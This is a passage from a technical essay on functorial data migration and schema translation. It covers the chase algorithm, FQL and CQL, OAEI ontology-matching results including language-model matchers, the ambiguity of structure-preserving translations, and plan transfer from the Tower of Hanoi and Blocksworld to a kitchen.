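Σ can also run forever on a valid translation. Spivak's example of Amy needs only two placeholders, because one fact makes every mother the mother of her own first child. Without this fact, the first child would need another mother, who would need another first child, and so on. Schultz and Wisnesky avoid a similar chain of managers by declaring that the management hierarchy has only two levels. In their example, three employees with unknown managers produce six rows, one for each employee and one for each placeholder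 manager.

Π can produce even larger results. Spivak and Wisnesky start with a table containing only Alice and Bob, and translate it into a schema whose one table has a column that points back to the same table. The schema has no facts declaring paths equal, so following the column repeatedly gives infinitely many different paths. Each row of the result chooses Alice or Bob for every path, and there are so many ways to do this that even an infinite list couldn't contain all the rows.

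*Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (Meyers, Spivak and Wisnesky, 2022) calculates Σ by adapting the chase, a database algorithm for repairing data that breaks given rules. The chase fixes each violation by adding placeholders or merging values until the data satisfies every rule. For Σ, the rules require that every row has exactly one entry in each column, that the target schema's facts hold, and that the source columns keep their original entries.

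The example has five faculty members, four students and two teaching assistants. Each assistant also has a faculty record and a student record. The target schema adds a table of persons, and its one fact is that an assistant's faculty and student records lead to the same person.

| Stage | Faculty | Students | Assistants | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old rows | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add a placeholder for each missing entry | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
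| Match the old links | 5 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Apply the fact about assistants | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

At the second stage, the program hasn't yet looked up the assistants' existing records, so it gives each assistant a placeholder faculty record and a placeholder student record. The third stage merges the placeholders with the existing records. The last stage merges each assistant's two person records, which leaves 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 persons.

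No algorithm can determine in advance, for every input, whether the process will stop. But Meyers and colleagues prove that their version of the chase stops whenever the result of Σ is finite. The ordinary chase lacks this guarantee because its rules usually require at least one suitable entry instead of exactly one.

Ordinary chase programs also distinguish real values from placeholders, and they report a failure if a rule would make two different real values equal. The version for Σ treats every value as a placeholder, so it merges the two instead. This is why it combined Hilbert, Russell and Turing into one employee, when a failure report would have been more useful.

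Speed was a serious problem for the early software. In June 2017, Schultz and Wisnesky's program took 446 seconds to compute the tables for 4,000 rows of random medical data, using the fastest of three theorem provers. On a larger financial schema, 1,530 rows took 1,150 seconds with a slower prover. Meyers and colleagues' algorithm processes whole tables at once instead of single rows. They tested it on a laptop, using random versions of the teaching-assistant example with up to 12 million rows, and it ran about ten times as fast as the other algorithms for Σ in the test. The test included only categorical algorithms running inside the same program, so we can't tell from it how they compare with commercial data-integration software.

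### Which operations SQL can run

Most companies already keep their data in SQL databases, which have been optimised for decades. Spivak and Wisnesky work out when a program can translate the three operations into basic SQL queries. The queries can select rows, drop columns, combine tables and take unions. They also need a way to generate new row labels, because Δ can copy a table and Π creates new rows.

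| Operation | Condition for their translation into SQL |
|---|---|
| Δ | none |
| Σ | each source table has columns that exactly match those of its target table |
| Π | both schemas have finitely many different paths, and their attributes correspond one to one |

The airline's two seat tables meet the condition for Σ because they and the combined table all have a price and a position. T1 and T2 don't meet it, because T1 has no salaries and T2 has no SSNs. Spivak and Wisnesky say that basic SQL cannot express Σ in general, even with a form of union that fills gaps with NULLs.

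The condition on attributes prevents another kind of infinite result. Suppose the source has one row, Alice, and the target adds an integer column. Π then contains a separate row for Alice for every integer, because the source doesn't restrict the column's value.

Spivak and Wisnesky built these translations into a language called FQL (Functorial Query Language), in which every query is a Δ followed by a Π and then a Σ that meet these conditions. Any two such queries run in sequence can be combined into a single query of the same form. FQL can also express the basic SQL queries, but it needs an extra operation to merge rows with identical attributes. For example, if a table has the rows (x, y) and (x, z), using Δ to drop the second column leaves two rows that both contain x, and the extra operation merges them into one.

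### A supply-chain scenario

Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues tried FQL on a manufacturing problem from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An online portal lists what suppliers' machines can do, such as drill holes as small as half a centimetre in metal. NIST researchers wanted the portal to cover materials too, for example by recording that a machine can drill iron. They kept the portal's data in Microsoft Access and the materials information in an OWL ontology. A second ontology connected the two vocabularies, since one used "iron" where the other used "ferrous", and an OWL reasoner answered the queries.

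The FQL team didn't have a good understanding of how OWL relates to FQL, so they simplified the ontologies considerably, going through them by hand to extract a parent for each material and a list of synonyms. The portal's schema needed little change because each table already had an ID column, columns of strings or numbers, and columns pointing to other tables.

Their first step was to find all the ancestors of each material. They used a schema S for the parents, a schema T for a list of pairs, and a translation from T to S for each number n:

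```
S:    Material -- parent -->  Material

T:    is-a     -- left   -->  Material
      is-a     -- right  -->  Material

F_n:  is-a      goes to  Material
      Material  goes to  Material
      left      goes to  the trivial path
      right     goes to  parent, followed n times
```

Δ along F_1 pairs every material with its parent, just as Δ turned a machine into a graph earlier. Suppose stainless steel's parent is steel, and steel's parent is metal. F_1 then gives the pairs (stainless steel, steel) and (steel, metal), F_2 gives (stainless steel, metal), and F_0 pairs each material with itself. The team took the union of the results for n from 0 to 3 to include ancestors up to three steps away.

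Next, they joined these pairs with the synonyms to get a list in the portal's vocabulary, added any further pairs that followed from these, and joined the result with the portal's data. The last join involved so many tables that they wrote an extension to generate the code for it. The project took about 2,000 lines of code, of which 1,800 defined schemas and data.

To test the result, they ran one of NIST's queries, a search for a certain kind of machining in either of two stainless steels. It returned two rows on the original data and many more on the enriched data. This shows that FQL can express the task, but the team acknowledge that SQL could have done everything in the scenario with longer code. They report no timings and no comparison of their answers with those of NIST's system.

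They also don't report whether the extra rows were correct. They attribute these rows to the many kinds of pre-hardened stainless steel in the list of pairs. A machine that can drill any metal can drill iron, but a machine that can work one kind of stainless steel may not be able to work another. Someone who knows the machines would have to check the direction of each inference.

Breiner, Jones and colleagues (2016) returned to the same task in *Using Category Theory to facilitate multiple manufacturing service database integration* to illustrate the approach, and argued that it can be more flexible and robust when information changes. Wisnesky's company makes a stronger claim in NIST's *SBIR Success Story*, a page about the small-business grants that funded it. The company says its tool "compared favorably" with existing ones because users only had to identify where the portal and the materials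 data overlapped. With existing techniques, they would have had to describe the whole portal in terms of the materials data. The advantage is plausible, but the page gives no figures for it. Neither the company's statement nor the FQL paper reports a controlled comparison, which would measure people's time and errors as they did the same integration with both kinds of tool.

### From FQL to CQL and AlgebraicJulia

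The FQL team found they could often write a query in SQL's select-from-where style when they had no idea how to write it as a combination of Σ, Π and Δ. Such queries also ran faster, so the team recommended making this style a basic part of any similar language. FQL's successors, OPL and AQL, added the algebraic treatment of data types, and AQL later became CQL (Categorical Query Language). CQL is open source, although a US patent granted in February 2022 covers the work in Meyers and colleagues' paper.

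Daimler and Wisnesky describe a quantum chemistry project with chemical engineers at Stanford that used CQL. Chemists simulate how electrons behave in materials but seldom share the calculations, because they can't be sure that others will interpret them correctly. A calculation's formation energy, for example, depends on an arbitrary choice of reference substances. With CQL, a chemist writes a schema containing the rules that the data must obey, and the theorem prover checks that any translation into another schema preserves these rules. If a translation doesn't, CQL won't export the data. This catches structural mistakes, though not mismatched concepts, before anyone moves data. Many companies instead clean and check their data afterwards.

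AlgebraicJulia is a separate family of packages for the programming language Julia, aimed more at scientific computing than at company databases. *Categorical Data Structures for Technical Computing* describes its main data structure, the acset (short for "attributed C-set"). An acset is an instance of a schema whose attributes have fixed types, much like Spivak and Wisnesky's typed instances. Graphs with weighted edges and ordinary data tables are both acsets, so a programmer can write an operation once and use it on either. The implementation generates code for each schema, which makes it about as fast as software written specifically for graphs.

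## Choosing among possible translations

Someone has to supply the translation that functorial data migration starts from. In *Metaphor*, a blog post about a web tool for functorial data migration, Durusau (2014) considered two schemas, one with a single column called firstName and the other with a single column called givenName. Durusau had no trouble mapping one to the other, but asked, "On what basis did I make such a mapping?" A second person who doesn't know the basis can't be sure that their own mappings agree with it.

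Spivak and Kent value functors for specifying exactly how two authors' concepts correspond, instead of leaving the comparison to the reader's imagination. But a functor records only the correspondence, not the reasons for it. A functor that sends firstName to givenName is the same whether its author compared the two lists of names, asked whoever keeps the records, or guessed from the headings. Pérez and Spivak's linguistic functors also need people to endorse them, but those people don't have to give their reasons.

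The reasons matter more when the headings are unhelpful. Durusau (2017), in *Where Do We Write Down Subject Identifications?*, uses spreadsheets from the energy company Enron as an example. Column F of one spreadsheet contains dates with a month and a day but no year. Before converting them, someone has to find out the year, the calendar and what happened on those dates. If they keep only the converted data, the next person has to find all this out again. Durusau proposes writing down the answers for each column. An olog's author could put some of them in the labels, though no theorem about ologs would use them.

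### Six translations of a payment

Nobody would need a separate basis if the structure of two schemas always determined how to match them. Here is a small schema, with no facts, for which it doesn't:

```
a payment  -- has as payer  -->  a person
a payment  -- has as payee  -->  a person
```

There are six translations from this schema to itself.

| "a payment" goes to | "a person" goes to | payer goes to | payee goes to |
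|---|---|---|---|
| a payment | a person | payer | payee |
| a payment | a person | payee | payer |
| a payment | a person | payer | payer |
| a payment | a person | payee | payee |
| a person | a person | the trivial path | the trivial path |
| a payment | a payment | the trivial path | the trivial path |

Swapping the two types would require a path from a person to a payment, which the schema doesn't have. All six translations preserve the structure, so a program that checks only structure would accept all of them.

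The second translation swaps payers and payees. If a shop moved its accounts along it, the new records would show the shop paying all its customers. Applying the swap twice restores the original roles, so the swap is an equivalence, and Δ, Σ and Π all move data along it without loss. Recovering the original data after a round trip is therefore no evidence that a translation matches the right concepts.

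Extra structure can rule out some mistakes. Suppose only account holders can receive payments, so the payee aspect points to a new type, "an account holder", which has an aspect "is" to "a person". The swap then fails, because a payer might not have an account. But someone could still map the payer aspect to the path through the account holder, which would make every payee pay themselves.

### Ann and Bob

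Data may not narrow the choice that the structure leaves open. Under Spivak and Kent's precise definition, a translation is meaningful if we can assign each old row to a new row in a way that respects every aspect. Suppose the old and new tables each contain one payment, from Ann to Bob. Seen through the swap, the new tables have Bob as the payer and Ann as the payee. We can assign the payment to itself, Ann to Bob, and Bob to Ann. The old payer then goes to the payer in the swapped view, and the old payee goes to the payee, so the swap counts as meaningful, as do the other five translations.

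Suppose we already know that the two Anns are the same person, and so are the two Bobs. The swap then fails, because Ann is the payer in the old tables but Bob is the payer in the swapped view. The other four wrong translations fail too. If we knew only that the two Bobs were the same, we could still rule out the swap, but not the translation that sends both aspects to payee, because that translation lets us assign Ann to Bob.

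Extra rows may not rule out the swap. If Ann also pays Carol, and we don't know who anyone is, the swap still passes because we can assign both payments to the one between Ann and Bob, and both Bob and Carol to Ann. The swap fails if we must assign different rows to different rows, since Ann pays twice and nobody in the swapped view does. We can therefore use the pattern of payments to distinguish payers from payees, but only if the two tables cover much the same events.

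Knowing the people is not always enough either. If Bob pays Ann back the same amount, the swap passes even with Ann and Bob fixed, because we can match each payment to the other. Someone would have to identify the payments as well.

Data helps us choose a translation when something other than the translation connects particular old rows to particular new ones.

### What can anchor the data

A shared identifier is the simplest anchor. If both tables include the bank's transaction numbers, we can match the payments without knowing what "payer" means in either. But the identifier has to pick out only one thing. In another post from 2017, Durusau points out that "Paris" needs a country, and in the United States also a state, but that even "Paris, Ohio" is ambiguous because Ohio has two places with that name.

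Shared observations can also help in choosing a translation. If two bookkeepers watch Ann hand Bob a banknote and each records it, they know that the two rows describe the same event. Similarly, an agent that changes its world model can describe the same sensor readings in both models. But the shared observation doesn't fully determine the translation, because one bookkeeper may have recorded a loan and the other a gift.

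The third kind of anchor is human judgement. In an example from Pérez and Spivak, a person endorses Abraham Lincoln as an instance of "a US president", 16 as an instance of "an integer", and the link between them given by the usual order of presidents. A group can endorse a phrase only if every member does and they have "agreed to a common understanding" of it. The definition assumes this agreement but gives no way to test it.

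Durusau's question applies to anchors too, because someone must have had a basis for deciding that the two Anns were the same person. The question is usually easier to answer for anchors than for columns, since a clerk can phone Ann to check.

### How matching programs perform

Finding correspondences between ontologies is a research field called ontology matching. According to *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), matching programs use concept labels, the structure of the hierarchy, instances and logical axioms. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared such programs since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 20 systems and 12 sets of tests. OAEI (2026) scheduled the next results for 30 September 2026.

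The organisers compare each program's output with a reference list, which experts usually compile. Precision is the share of proposed matches that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the program finds. The F-measure combines the two into a score between 0 and 1. The baseline below matches only identical labels, and Agent-OM is a system built on language models.

| Test | Baseline | Best system | Agent-OM |
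|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | 0.766 | 0.941 (Matcha) | 0.920 |
| Organising conferences | 0.53 | 0.65 (ALIN) | 0.61 |
| Digital humanities | not given | 0.64 (Matcha) | 0.43 |
| Archaeology in four languages | not given | 0.33 (Agent-OM) | 0.33 |

The anatomy test has 2,744 mouse concepts and 3,304 human ones. Pairing concepts with identical labels finds 62% of the correct matches and produces almost no wrong ones. On the conference ontologies, this method finds only 41%, and the best programs improve on the baseline by about 0.1. The anatomy scores also look less impressive when matches with identical labels are excluded, with Matcha finding 82% of the remaining matches and Agent-OM finding 70%.

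When the conference ontologies are in different languages, the best score falls to 0.44. LogMap, one of the longest-running systems, still proposes mostly correct matches, but it finds only a tenth of those on the list.

One test consists of 50,435 unlabelled records from pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect responses to drugs. Each record links drugs, genetic factors and effects, such as codeine having no effect in patients with a certain version of a gene. Like a payment in the example above, a record has no name, so a program has to recognise it by what it is linked to. No system matched any of these records in 2025. Some versions of LogMap matched the drugs and genetic factors but not the records, which OAEI (2025) attributes to the missing labels. The other systems crashed, so the test is better evidence of what the programs rely on than of how well matching by structure could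 work.

Labels can also mislead. After a test on ontologies for reusing materials, OAEI (2025) warned that some false matches came from relying on similar words and ignoring their meanings.

The reference lists depend on judgement. For the conference ontologies, the organisers also have a version of the list in which a group of people voted on each match. When the organisers counted only matches with at least half the votes, one system's recall rose from 0.42 to 0.53, although its output was the same.

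A translation may also need more complex correspondences than most programs look for. For example, one conference ontology might have a type "an accepted paper", while another has papers and decisions. The first type matches a paper whose decision is acceptance, which an olog's author would define as a pullback. In the 2025 test of such matches on conference ontologies, Matcha was the only participant and got none right. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* of another test concludes that most systems also have limited support for matches in which one concept is broader than the other or only overlaps it.

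### Asking a person or a language model

Some programs have a person judge doubtful matches. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues simulated that person's answers, making them wrong at a chosen rate. On the conference ontologies, ALIN requested answers on roughly 550 possible matches and LogMap on about 246.

| Answers | ALIN | LogMap |
|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| All correct | 0.790 | 0.723 |
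| 10% wrong | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| 20% wrong | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| 30% wrong | 0.574 | 0.680 |

At a 20% error rate, ALIN would have done better without human help. Most of the matches it presented for review were wrong, so even a modest error rate produced many false approvals, and only 36% of the "yes" answers were correct. Human judgement can help in choosing a translation, but the person has to be quite reliable, especially if the program depends heavily on the answers.

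*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) replaces the person with a language model, which judges only the matches that the matching program leaves uncertain. The method ranked in the top two overall on OAEI's large biomedical ontologies. Without training examples, LogMapLLM, the version of LogMap with a language model, beat plain LogMap on all five tasks, but only by 0.015 to 0.046. A version of LogMap that uses other biomedical ontologies instead of a language model did best on two of the five.

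Agent-OM relies more heavily on language models, and its results vary more. It came second on anatomy but scored only 0.211 on one of the biomedical tasks, where the best system scored 0.782. Qiang, Wang and Taylor used GPT-4o and Llama 3 (*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, 2025). Both are far behind the models of late 2026, so current models would probably do better.

Good scores on public tests may not carry over to new ontologies. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study in which Macilenti and colleagues tried a prompting method from OAEI's tests on a larger, unpublished set of matches. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs where one concept was broader than the other. The team blamed these pairs and the number of possible matches. The models may also have seen the public tests' answers in training.

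Rovai (2026), in *Open Ontologies*, found that a simple rule called stable matching raised the anatomy score from 0.728 to 0.832, while changing the weights of the different kinds of evidence made almost no difference. Stable matching uses each concept at most once and leaves no two concepts that would both score higher with each other than with their current partners. The limit of one use per concept resembles the example of the payments to Bob and Carol, where the swap failed once different rows had to go to different rows. But the same method scored only 0.438 on the conference ontologies, and eight systems in the 2025 round did better on anatomy.

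### Checking the structure of a match

None of OAEI's measures tests whether a proposed match is a functor. In the conference test, two of the seven systems match only types, so they don't produce the part of a functor that maps aspects.

The closest test is coherence. A match is incoherent if it leaves the merged ontology with a concept that can't have any instances. For example, if reviews are documents, reviewers are people and nothing is both, matching "review" with "reviewer" leaves both concepts empty. On the anatomy test, only four of the eleven systems produced a coherent match, and all four were versions of LogMap. On the conference test, which has 21 pairs of ontologies, ALIN had the best score, 0.65, but seven of its matches were incoherent, as were eight of Agent-OM's. LogMap scored 0.64 with no incoherent matches, so a program can avoid incoherence without giving up much accuracy.

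The organisers also count violations of conservativity, which occur when a match implies a new relationship between two concepts from the same original ontology. ALIN had 111 and LogMap had 21. These are warnings more than errors, since people may merge ontologies in order to reach new conclusions. In the earlier example, this is how the building office learned that employees sit on their manager's floor.

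CQL's theorem prover checks the full condition for a functor, but the user has to supply the translation. A matching program could propose translations for CQL to check. CQL would reject any that broke a fact, but it would still accept one that swapped payers and payees, so someone would need an anchor to rule out the swap.

### Goguen's doubts about fixed meanings

In *Ontology, Society, and Ontotheology* (2004), Joseph Goguen, who helped create institution theory, raised the more basic worry that a formal ontology captures only logical relations between terms. It can include the rule that all humans are mammals, but not the meanings of "human" and "mammal" or awkward cases such as cyborgs. Goguen also drew on sociologists who hold that context emerges from what people are doing, so nobody can specify it completely in advance.

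In Goguen's example of a bad translation, a scholar who writes down Balinese music in Western notation, with its twelve equal steps to the octave, may conclude that Balinese scales are flawed, although they are correct in Balinese musicians' own theory. Goguen also considers combining the concepts "house" and "boat", which can give a houseboat, a boathouse, an amphibious vehicle or a boat for moving houses. He and a colleague counted 44 less obvious results. As with the payments, the structure alone does not determine which one people want.

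Goguen also considered fully automatic schema matching infeasible. The anatomy results suggest this was too pessimistic for fields with a settled vocabulary, but the conference results are closer to what he expected. His group built a tool that asks its user about the decisions that will save the most work later, much as LogMap now asks a language model.

Goguen still thought ontologies had "genuine promise" in well-understood areas, such as orders within a car maker's supply chain. He also considered category theory useful because it is very abstract and brings few assumptions of its own, provided people remember that anything they write in it is an imperfect model for a particular purpose.

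Spivak and Kent can accept most of this, since they intend an olog to record only its author's view, not the fixed, context-free meaning of a word. This reply works less well for translations, because an author can decide what their own labels mean but not whether another person's labels mean the same. The two people have to find that out, and the answer may change as they use the words in new ways. Two firms may agree that "payer" means the same in both their ologs, then discover that it doesn't when a parent first pays a child's bill. One firm records the parent as the payer and the other records the child, and the translation they agreed on doesn't determine which is right.

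## Transferring robot plans and scientific models

Researchers have applied functorial data migration to robots that need to reuse a plan in a new setting, and to programs that revise a scientific theory while keeping their old results. In both cases, as when an agent replaces its world model, something made with the old concepts has to work with the new ones.

### Planning domains as schemas

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. It works within a planning domain, which consists of an ontology and a list of possible actions. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. Its ontology includes blocks and pairs of blocks in which one is on the other.

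Even a small change to the ontology can force engineers to redefine the actions and plan again. In *Automating Transfer of Robot Task Plans using Functorial Data Migrations*, Aguinaldo, Patterson and Regli (2024) propose translating the existing plan instead. They treat the ontology as a schema and each state of the world as an instance of that schema.

An action is a rule made of three small instances: what must be true beforehand, what stays the same, and what is true afterwards. For example, before the robot unstacks a block, the block must be on another one and have nothing on top of it, and the gripper must be empty. Afterwards, the gripper holds the block. To apply the rule, a program finds a match for the "before" instance in the current state, removes whatever doesn't stay the same, and adds whatever becomes true.

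| Planning | Category theory |
|---|---|
| ontology | schema |
| state | instance |
| action | rule for replacing part of an instance |
| plan | sequence of actions, each matched to part of a state |
| analogy | translation from the new ontology to the old one |
| plan transfer | Δ |

The translation goes from the new ontology to the old one because Δ moves data in the opposite direction to the translation. Once someone has written the translation, a program can use it to transfer any plan from the old domain to the new one.

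### From the Tower of Hanoi to Blocksworld

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Aguinaldo (2025), in *Analogies in Planning using Functorial Data Migrations*, a post on the AlgebraicJulia blog, turns a solution of this puzzle into a plan for Blocksworld. The translation therefore goes from Blocksworld to Hanoi. These are the main parts of the two schemas, with simpler names:

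```
Hanoi:        Disk     -- is on         -->  Peg
              Smaller  -- smaller disk  -->  Disk
              Smaller  -- larger disk   -->  Disk

Blocksworld:  On       -- upper block   -->  Block
              On       -- lower block   -->  Block
```

Both schemas also have a column for whether a disk or block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Blocksworld has another for whether a block is on the table.

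Aguinaldo sends blocks to disks and "clear" to "clear". Hanoi has no table like On, so On goes to a query that finds every pair of disks on the same peg, with the smaller disk as the upper block. This is more than a plain translation, which would send each type to a single type. A short piece of ordinary code fills in the last column by checking whether a disk is the largest on its peg.

In the example, disk 1 is the smallest and disk 3 the largest. Disks 1 and 3 start on peg 1, disk 2 starts on peg 2, and the goal is to have all three on peg 1. The solution moves disk 1 to peg 3, disk 2 to peg 1, and disk 1 back to peg 1.

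| State | Disk 1 | Disk 2 | Disk 3 | Rows of On | Blocks on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | peg 1 | peg 2 | peg 1 | 1 on 3 | 2, 3 |
| After the first move | peg 3 | peg 2 | peg 1 | none | 1, 2, 3 |
| After the second move | peg 3 | peg 1 | peg 1 | 2 on 3 | 1, 3 |
| Goal | peg 1 | peg 1 | peg 1 | 1 on 2, 1 on 3, 2 on 3 | 3 |

A robot could pass through these Blocksworld states by moving block 1 to the table, stacking block 2 on block 3, and stacking block 1 on block 2. The goal state lists block 1 as on block 3 even though block 2 is between them, so "on" here means "somewhere above". To restore the usual meaning, the query would have to require that no disk is in between, but a query of this kind can't require that something is absent.

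The Hanoi states above follow Aguinaldo's description of the solution. The post's tables list different states, in which disk 3 moves out from under disk 1, then lands on the smaller disk 2, and finally disks 2 and 3 move together. These moves all break the rules of the puzzle. Both versions give the same Blocksworld states because Blocksworld doesn't record pegs, so the mistake doesn't show in the result.

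Another mistake does affect the result. In every state, the post marks disk 2 as not clear, although nothing is on top of it until the last move. The migration copies this value to block 2. Blocksworld robots may pick up only clear blocks, so a program that checked the rules would reject the move that stacks block 2 on block 3.

Migrated states therefore don't always form an executable plan. Aguinaldo migrates only the states, so someone still has to find actions that lead from each state to the next. If the "clear" column is correct, such actions always exist for a legal Hanoi solution, because each move takes a disk from the top of one stack and puts it on top of another or on an empty peg. But we know this from the rules of the two games, and the translation doesn't guarantee it.

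Aguinaldo leaves the migration of actions for later, partly because of the code for the "on the table" column. An action describes only part of a state, and the code can compute a different value for that part than for the whole state. If the part contains disk 2 and its peg but not disk 3, the code marks block 2 as on the table, although it is not on the table in the full goal state. This example rules out Aguinaldo's suspicion that the migration is a functor, because a map between instances must preserve these values.

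Aguinaldo also considers using a Blocksworld plan to solve Hanoi, and concludes that there is no true analogy in this direction because Blocksworld has no pegs or sizes. The post suggests that a program could prove this by listing all the possible translations. However, the Hanoi schema can be translated into the Blocksworld schema by sending both disks and pegs to blocks, "is on" to the trivial path, and Smaller to On. Every block then becomes a disk on its own peg. A program would list this translation, and a person would have to recognise that it is useless.

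### From coloured blocks to a sandwich

Aguinaldo and colleagues' main case study transfers a plan from a version of Blocksworld with coloured blocks to a kitchen. They based the kitchen's ontology on AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, and included only the types needed to make a sandwich. Their translation maps sliced bread to purple blocks, lettuce to green, tomato to red, plates to yellow and knives to blue.

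The original problem has six blocks, including a yellow block with two purple ones stacked on it. The goal is a stack of purple, green, red, purple and yellow blocks, from top to bottom. An eight-step plan takes off the upper purple block, adds the red and green ones, and puts the purple one back on top. In the kitchen, the same eight steps make a lettuce and tomato sandwich on a plate.

The kitchen's actions come from Blocksworld, so nobody has to define them separately. But AI2-THOR has no actions for stacking and unstacking, so the simulator can't run the plan as it is. The coloured blocks also have no temperature, mass or material, so the translation sets these to 0, 0 and "Unknown". Aguinaldo and colleagues note that such defaults can invalidate a plan that depends on those values, such as one with a weight limit for stacking.

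A plan still reaches its goal after a plain Δ migration. Δ preserves gluing because it has a right adjoint, so applying an action and then migrating the result gives the same state as migrating the original state and the action first, then applying the action in the new domain. This holds for each action in turn, so the new plan ends in the translation of the old plan's final state. The old final state contains the old goal, and Δ also preserves inclusions, so the new final state contains the translated goal.

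The proof doesn't cover the sandwich, because the translation sends sliced bread to a query (for purple blocks) instead of a type. Queries can break the proof. Suppose the new ontology has a type for ordered pairs of blocks of the same colour, including a block paired with itself. A state with one red block has one such pair. If an action adds another red block, there should be four pairs. But if we translate the state and the action separately and then apply the action, we get only two, because neither contained both blocks. The final state then lacks pairs that the translated goal requires. For migrations with queries, the team recommends a search that checks whether the final state contains the goal, but reports no result for the sandwich.

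Even for plain Δ, the guarantee concerns the translated goal, which may not be what anyone wants. Aguinaldo and colleagues point out that a translation can swap the upper and lower items in every stack and still be a functor. The goal of the kitchen plan would then be an upside-down sandwich with the plate on top. If such a swap were part of a plain Δ migration, the plan would still satisfy the guarantee, because the goal would be upside down too.

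They say that checking for a functor would at least rule out nonsense such as sending the kitchen's gripper to a block, but it seems that a functor can do this. In their kitchen, a gripper has one column, for the object it is holding. Because objects also go to blocks, that column can go to the trivial path from blocks to themselves. This turns every block into a gripper that is holding itself.

The team proposes measuring how well people understand the translations, whether a robot can carry out the new plans, and whether transferring a plan is faster than making a new one. They report no such measurements, so it is unclear whether the method saves effort.

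### Scientific theories that change their concepts

*Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science* (Wang and Buehler, 2026) uses the same mathematics to describe AI systems that do materials science research. In their account, a schema lists the kinds of things a system can produce, such as protein structures, simulations and models, and the tools that turn one kind into another. An instance contains everything the system has produced so far. The system searches when it adds results within a fixed schema, and it makes a discovery when evidence leads it to change the schema.

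Their account of a discovery has four steps:

1. A translation goes from the old schema to the new one.
2. Σ carries the old results along the translation.
3. A map from the carried results to the accepted new data identifies each old result in its new form.
4. Anything in the new data that no carried result maps to counts as new content.

The map in the third step exists exactly when the translation is meaningful by Spivak and Kent's test. Wang and Buehler also require the map used in that test to keep different old results separate, so that a change of theory can't silently merge two experiments.

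If no path leads from an old type to a new one, Σ leaves the new type's table empty, so any rows that appear there must be new content. If there is a path, new knowledge can go uncounted in the fourth step. Suppose astronomers have a table of planets and add a column for mass. Σ creates a placeholder for each planet's mass, and the comparison map sends the placeholders to the measured values. No masses are left over to count, although all of them are new measurements. Wang and Buehler would still register a discovery, because they record new columns separately.

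### A formula for protein flexibility

Wang and Buehler's first example is Builder/Breaker, a system that looks for a formula to predict which parts of a protein are most flexible. It uses two agents based on GPT-5.5. The Breaker chooses proteins likely to expose weaknesses in the current formula, and the Builder suggests changes to it. A program accepts a change if the change reduces the total number of bits needed to write down the formula and its errors on all the data collected so far.

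The formula starts from a standard model in which springs connect nearby amino acids. The final version combines how soft the protein is around an amino acid with how much that amino acid takes part in the protein's slowest large-scale motion:

```
flexibility  =  -0.133 + 0.224 × softness × (motion + 2.268)
```

Softness (on a logarithmic scale) and motion are measured relative to the protein's average, and the bracket is set to zero if negative. An amino acid therefore has high predicted flexibility if it is in a soft region and moves a lot with the rest of the protein.

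| Stage | Amino acids in the data | Bits saved by the accepted revision | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | not applicable | 0.48 |
| 1 | 263 | 9.0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 691 | 37.3 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1,171 | 54.3 | 0.41 |

The program accepted only 25 of 388 proposed changes. Each stage added harder proteins, so the last column doesn't show that the formula got worse. We also can't tell how much it improved, because Wang and Buehler didn't test all four versions on the same unseen proteins.

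They applied the category theory after the run had finished. For each revision, they built an old and a new schema from the saved records, copied the types the two shared, and checked which new types could be reached from old ones. The last revision added the product of softness and motion, which needs two inputs. An arrow in an ordinary category has only one input, so they extended the theory to multicategories, whose arrows can have several.

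This analysis distinguishes a new way of combining old quantities from a change of coefficients. However, the test based on bits had already selected the formula. Ordinary code could have done the later analysis by comparing two lists of types and following arrows through a graph. The count of new content for the last revision also includes 480 added amino acids, which are more data rather than a new concept.

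### A network of fibres

The second example uses CategoryScienceClaw, which adds categorical records to an existing system of research agents. It stores each result with its type, the tool that made it and the earlier results it depends on. It also keeps rejected models, so a reader can see what the accepted one was compared with.

In the fibre-network example, the system receives data on 12 fibres and a table of the network's stress as it stretches. It finds that the fibres tend to point in one direction, at about 48 degrees, and that the network's stiffness is 119.4 kilopascals. It compares a model based only on the number of fibres with one based on their orientation and the stiffness. The second model scores better by 123.9 points on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. The new content includes the fibres' orientation, the stiffness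 model and the record of the comparison.

This is weak evidence that orientation matters. The example has only one network, so neither the number of fibres nor their orientation changes as the network stretches. The stress closely follows a straight line, and Wang and Buehler's equation for this line includes the stiffness but not the orientation. To test whether orientation matters, they would need several networks whose fibres point in different directions. They don't present the example as empirical validation.

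The software also does less than the mathematics describes. Wang and Buehler acknowledge that it doesn't enforce a schema or calculate Σ to fill in missing information. Instead, it scores possible next steps by urgency and by how well their types match. A conventional database that records the origin of each result could do most of this.

The theory is more useful as a specification for future software. Wang and Buehler prove that two valid changes of schema combine into one valid change if accepting a set of results carried over to a new schema also means accepting any part of it that is carried further. A program that met their conditions could trace old evidence through a series of revisions.

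### The need for an explicit schema

In all of these examples, someone wrote down the schemas before moving any data. Δ and Σ need a list of types, the arrows between them and the facts they obey. A neural network that has learned to predict its environment doesn't come with such a list. It has numerical weights and internal activity. Even if it uses something like the concept of a block, nobody has labelled which part of the activity represents blocks. If an agent replaces one such network with another, a translation has no schemas to connect.

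One response is to extract a schema from what the system has learned or produced. Wang and Buehler list this as an open problem. They would like programs to learn schemas from scientific papers, code, equations and laboratory protocols, but engineers currently choose the schemas.

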